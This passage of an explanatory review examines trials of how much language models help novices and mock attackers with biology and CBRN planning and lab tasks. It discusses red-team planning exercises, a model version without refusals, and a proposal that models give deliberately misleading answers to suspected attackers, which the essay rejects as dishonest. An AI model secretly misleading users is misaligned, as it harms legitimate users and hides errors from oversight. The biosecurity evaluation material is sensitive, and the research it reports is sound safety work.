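| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Later test found proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The gap between the groups after two attempts is one person, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the size of the effect, and Romero-Severson and colleagues present it as a pilot. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. This probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden some of the model's failures.

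One person in each group finished every step but had no detectable proinsulin. Their bacteria had grown as expected, so they had seen no sign along the way that something was wrong. Participants in the written trial could at least compare several answers, but in the laboratory the decisive check came from specialists using a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their weight.

While preparing the trial, the researchers also tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could talk and see through a camera. It often made up details of the equipment, confidently telling volunteers to press a red button on devices that had none. Volunteers could easily catch this error by looking at the machine, but they were left confused and still didn't know how to work it.

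The problem seemed to disappear with o1, which participants used in the actual trial. But they complained that its answers were too detailed and slowed them down. Long answers also give a novice more to judge, with no indication of which details matter.

### Separating bad judgement from unpractised hands

A novice may fail at the bench because she accepted a wrong instruction, ignored a right one, or followed a right one clumsily. In written tasks, the score of the model working alone helps narrow down the cause, but laboratory tasks have no such score because a chatbot can't do the experiment by itself. The laboratory trials therefore measure uplift but not assisted underperformance.

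The usual way to separate such causes is to change one at a time. Researchers could have had trained technicians follow the instructions that novices got from a model, and had novices follow instructions that experts had checked. If the technicians succeeded where the novices had failed, the instructions were fine and the problem lay in the novices' technique. Neither laboratory trial made these comparisons.

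The results of the larger trial still offer some clues, because its tasks made different demands:

- Measuring out liquids depends heavily on practice, yet about four in five people succeeded in both groups. People with models needed a median of five attempts and people without needed eight.
- Keeping cells alive takes careful handling and an eye for whether they look healthy. Experts had expected this to be a major obstacle for people without a teacher, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. Models seem to have helped by supplying usable step-by-step instructions.
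- Joining DNA requires correct choices before anyone picks up a tube. Models made many mistakes here, and people with them did no better than people without.

Bad output and the failure to recognise it seem to have mattered most for joining DNA. For the virus task, it is harder to separate poor advice from a lack of manual skill, because participants had to keep their cells alive and then choose materials. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants decided how to divide their time and some of the harder tasks became available later.

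Other evidence points to skills that text conveys poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. A novice may trust an accurate description of healthy cells and still not recognise them under a microscope. Practice might close this gap, but better judgement of the model's output would not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that unwritten know-how and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts, and that the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks is mixed.

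The difference between the written and laboratory results doesn't by itself measure the importance of manual skill. The trials used different people, tasks and standards of success, and their results differ less than the headlines suggest. At the upper end of the laboratory interval, the success rate with models is 2.6 times the rate without them. The written trial's gain was about 3.5 times, and some of that came from questions where novices without a model were close to guessing.

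### Newer models

No published trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Anthropic has given a 2026 model to biologists with doctorates, but they wrote plans and did no experiments. The models in the written trial are also more than a year older than those now on sale. Only 11% of its participants used Claude Opus 4, the newest model available to them, which was released halfway through the trial.

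Better models could help novices with some of the obstacles in these trials more than others. If a model analyses sequences correctly, a novice who accepts its list of materials unchecked will get the right ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* mentions specialised biology systems that already make far fewer errors of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that software that lets a model plan, use other programs and act on their results can make it more capable. Such systems take over part of the judgement that novices seem to lack.

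The researchers warn against treating the laboratory trial's result as an estimate of the worst case. They excluded some real difficulties, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified others. But they expect novices to get better at using models, and their participants had chatbots without tools built for laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and commented on its design, but had no authority over it.

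## Whether attackers without expertise would suffer the same losses

The novices in the biology trials worked for a limited time on tasks that researchers had chosen, and they didn't need to work in secret. Someone who wants to cause harm picks the task, may work on it for months and has to keep it secret. Misplaced trust in a model could therefore reduce such a person's performance more or less than it reduced the participants'.

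Nobody can run a trial on real attackers. Researchers instead ask volunteers to play an attacker and write a plan, which experts grade. The volunteers never carry out their plans, so the grades are predictions of how well they would work. Most of these exercises also include no score for the model alone. They can show uplift, and sometimes how people dealt with wrong output, but rarely how far people fell short of the model.

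### Why attackers might lose as much or more

Attackers have few safe ways to find out that a model was wrong, since asking for help or testing an answer may expose them. Even without that risk, people in an early exercise at RAND found it hard to tell whether a model was helping them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 small teams play groups planning a biological attack. Of the 12 main teams, four had only the internet and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours planning over seven weeks. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan reached the range the researchers called satisfactory.

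Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the web and scored 3.64, about the same as the teams without a model. Model B answered more freely, and its users scored 2.96. Mouton and colleagues suggest that Model B may have given wrong information that the teams didn't check, and also that checking its answers used up their time. One team was generally pleased with Model B and got the lowest score of the 12. Another found its answers inconsistent and thought the work of verifying them might cancel out any benefit.

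Two extra teams were more like attackers without expertise, since their members knew little about biology or language models. Both had a model, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. The model did not make up for their inexperience, but it is unclear whether it hurt them, because no inexperienced team worked without one.

The study was too small to settle much. The researchers estimated that it could have detected a difference of about one point on the scale, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limits of this study and another from the same period made their findings inconclusive. OpenAI's planning trial from January 2024 had more participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, but was also inconclusive. Access to GPT-4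 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) provides the clearest case of people accepting a model's mistakes in such an exercise. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Esvelt asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone released a hypothetical organism. They had not seen a long report on its dangers that a group of scientists, including Esvelt, was about to publish. Ten of them had an hour with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two had an hour with web search alone. A language model then graded the answers against the report.

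The people with Claude scored 28 out of 100 on average and the two without it 43, though two people are too few for a meaningful comparison. A 2010 magazine article available online scored 36. In the conversations, Claude often claimed that the organism would be unable to grow, and participants largely accepted its first assertions, so they overlooked much of what the report had found.

Esvelt then questioned the same model himself for 15 minutes and got an answer that scored 80. He tried not to give anything away, and he kept asking for examples and second thoughts whether or not the model had been right. The gap of more than 50 points overstates what better judgement alone could have added, because Esvelt knew the right answer. He could avoid the tangents that had distracted the others, and he may have given hints without meaning to. An attacker without expertise would be in the participants'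 position, except that the participants knew some biology.

A model may also build on an attacker's own mistakes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a trial in which ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders noticed that the model sometimes worked out a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. This gave the participant pages of plausible text supporting an idea they already believed in. The graders judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed, and that even the best had technical gaps. The system card reports no control group, so the trial can't show whether the biologists would have made the same mistakes without the model.

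More than a dozen experts also tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic. Several independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that it may only seem more helpful there, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. The experts found that the model stated speculation as confidently as established facts, so a novice could not use its tone to decide what to check.

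The largest planning exercise suggests that good answers from a model don't necessarily lead to good plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that Amazon had not yet released, with 527 people who had little relevant training, typically at least one college course but no degree in the subject. Each planned an attack from the viewpoint of a fictional character. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

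The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The table shows how often experts rated the model's instructions at least as good as an expert's, and whether the plans materially improved.

| Type of attack | Instructions at expert level | Material improvement in plans |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
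| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows have almost the same share of expert-level instructions, but only the radiological plans improved materially. The participants with the chemical task may have failed to use good instructions, or a search engine may already have given people much of the same information. Gupta and colleagues did not have the model write plans by itself, so their results can't show which explanation is right. They report that Amazon added safeguards before the release and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again.

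Results also differed between people who started with the model and people who used it to revise their own plan. In at least one type of attack, the model significantly raised scores for one use and lowered them for the other. A trial that tests only one use can therefore give misleading results, because an attacker who already has a plan may gain or lose differently from one who starts from nothing.

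### Why attackers might lose less

Most participants in these exercises had far less time than a real attacker would have. Esvelt's had one hour and Anthropic's biologists had 16. In one of Anthropic's 2025 trials, contractors in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Esvelt points out that real attackers may be more persistent than his participants. Attackers could practise with a model for months, learn how to ask it questions and compare its answers with those of other models.

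But time improves judgement only if people get feedback. The freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers became more confident in wrong ones, and the students who got no feedback did not learn which assistant to trust. An attacker who spends months reading without testing anything could become more certain of a bad plan. Practice on harmless tasks with known answers would help more, since it would show the attacker the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

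Attackers also select themselves, unlike the volunteers researchers recruit. This might favour people with talent and determination, but it also favours people deeply committed to their idea, who may be especially inclined to accept output that supports it. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years. The median number of deaths in the 36 was zero, so motivation alone has rarely been enough. But these attacks came before useful language models, so they show only how people did without them.

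A trial's average score is also a poor guide to what the most capable few could do. If one person in 50 could write a workable plan with a model's help, a trial with ten participants would include no such person 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The average score would then look reassuring even though, among 1,000 attackers of the same ability, about 20 could do it. RAND's study had one such outlier, a team with a great deal of experience with language models but no background in biology or military operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, mostly because it read the scientific literature carefully, and it hardly used the model for the central parts of its plan. Its score is also somewhat inflated, because fewer experts graded its plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered other scores.

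Attackers could also avoid having to judge a model's output by accepting all of it or, for tasks on a computer, by letting an agent act alone. How much this would help depends on how good the model's plans are.

### Biologists with a newer model

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also reports a trial that compares people using a model with the model working alone. PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 critical points, and a mistake on any of them would make the procedure fail. The researchers used a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and also had it write five protocols alone as an agent.

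| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

On the full marking scheme, biologists with Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 and six biologists with only the internet scored 0.37, so the model helped a great deal. The biologists with the model did slightly worse than the model alone, but the difference of 0.3 failures could easily be due to chance. All five of the agent's protocols scored at least as well as the median biologist, but the best biologist made two critical mistakes and the agent's best protocol had three.

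The novices in the written trial by Zhang and colleagues also gained a lot, but scored 18 to 24 points below the best model on two sets of questions. The biologists may have lost less because they knew enough to follow good suggestions. But they also had a newer model and wrote one long document, while most of the novices' questions had no partial credit. Separating these explanations would require giving novices the biologists' task and model, and nobody has published such a trial.

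The agent's results matter more for attackers without expertise. A novice who handed in the agent's protocol unchanged would have scored about as well as a typical biologist using the model, without having to judge any of the output. But the novice would have to find and set up the extra tools that Anthropic gave the agent.

However, no protocol in the trial was complete. An average of 4.3 failures on 18 points is a failure rate of about 24% per point. If failures were independent and every point equally hard, a protocol would get all 18 right about 0.7% of the time (0.76¹⁸), compared with 1.1% for the model alone. Real failures probably cluster, so these figures are rough. But they show that the loss from people's misjudgement was tiny compared with how far the model's own work was from a working protocol. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because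 the procedure is difficult for experts too.

Newer models may have narrowed that distance. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a judgement that does not cover lone novices. Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with only basic scientific training develop such weapons. This was a precaution and did not mean Anthropic had found that the model helped them.

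The public evidence behind these judgements is thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the later model Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the experts needed to design a new kind of weapon. But it notes that Anthropic relied heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no outside organisation had checked the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests don't measure the physical obstacles, and that measuring them probably requires laboratory trials.

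### Misleading answers as a safeguard

If people without expertise accept wrong output, a developer could use that tendency against attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers to dangerous requests may deter misuse better than refusals. Attackers who are refused know they have hit a safeguard, so they rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A misleading answer may make them more confident and lead them to pursue an approach that doesn't work.

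Zhang and colleagues present this as an observation, but their trial didn't test it. They didn't deliberately give any group misleading answers, and few participants reported trouble with refusals.

RAND's results fit the suggestion. The teams whose model refused went back to the web and did about as well as teams without a model, while the teams whose model answered freely did 0.56 points worse on the nine-point scale. But that difference could be due to chance, and slow answers may explain part of it. A model's mistakes also led Esvelt's participants away from the right conclusion. In both cases, nobody designed the model's mistakes to deceive.

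The effect would depend on attackers not noticing the false answers. Someone who compares several models would see that one disagrees with the others, and an agent that tests its own work would find some of the errors. Once people knew that a company's model gave false answers, attackers would trust it less or switch to a model they can run on their own computers, where the company can't control the answers. Distrust might still do some good, since an attacker who suspects a trap may also reject correct answers.

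The most basic objection to training a model to deceive some users is that it is dishonest, and no user could be sure whether they were being deceived. People already find it hard to tell right output from wrong, and deliberate errors would make this harder for everyone.

Legitimate users would also suffer, because they ask many of the same questions. Suppose a million people ask a model about subjects with dangerous uses, and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 9,999 legitimate users, or about 111 for every attacker it catches. If the model refuses, a student or a hospital laboratory worker loses some time and looks for the answer elsewhere. If it misleads them, they may act on the answer and ruin an experiment or injure someone. Training doesn't reliably protect people from this, as the results from doctors who received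 planted errors show.

Misleading users also makes mistakes harder to find and correct, because a wrongly refused user can complain to the developer, while a wrongly misled user may never find out. Given these objections, a developer would need direct evidence of a large benefit before adopting the idea, and there is none so far. A model could instead say openly that it will leave out certain details. This would keep its answers honest, but it would also show the attacker where the safeguard is.

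### Which way the evidence leans for each kind of task

The table compares how much performance an attacker without expertise would probably lose by misjudging AI output with how much people in trials lost. It leaves out other obstacles, such as getting materials.

| Task | Likely loss for an attacker | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Smaller | Agents test their own commands, so the user has fewer answers to judge |
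| Fraud and persuasion | Probably smaller | The sender can judge the text by reading it and can try many messages |
| Written plans | About the same at present, smaller as models improve | Copying the model works about as well as judging its output, but the model still makes serious errors |
| Laboratory work | As large or larger | Tests are slow and ambiguous, and secrecy rules out help |

The evidence is strongest for hacking, though it comes mostly from practice systems. For fraud, the evidence is indirect because the persuasion experiments did not involve deception. For written plans, the best evidence comes from one trial with 12 biologists and five runs of a model. No trial has imposed secrecy on its participants, so the view of laboratory work rests mostly on reasoning about feedback and on the novices who ordered the wrong materials.

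### What a trial would have to record

A final grade can't show whether a plan is bad because the person trusted the wrong output, asked poor questions or had a poor model. The RAND researchers kept the chat logs and used them to explain the scores, but did not count how often teams rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones. To do so, researchers would have to record several things for each important decision in the task:

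- the model's answer when someone gives it the full problem directly
- every answer it gave the participant, and whether experts judge it right
- what the participant believed before seeing the answer, and what they finally decided
- any check they made, how long it took and what it showed

Suppose a task has 100 such decisions. The model alone gets 80 right, but participants' questions bring up the right answer only 65 times. They adopt it in 50 of those cases, and they correct four of the 35 wrong answers they see. They end up with 54 right decisions, 26 fewer than the model. They lose 30 right answers, 15 that never come up in the conversation and 15 that come up but go unused, and the four corrections offset a little of this loss. The 31 wrong answers they accept don't widen this gap further, but they may reduce uplift.

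Researchers can collect all of this with harmless, similarly structured tasks, such as a long laboratory procedure with a safe product. To learn more about attackers, they could forbid some participants to ask anyone for help, let others practise for weeks with feedback, and report the best results as well as the average. They could also compare the effects of refusals and deliberately misleading answers, if participants agree beforehand to possible deception and learn afterwards which answers were false.
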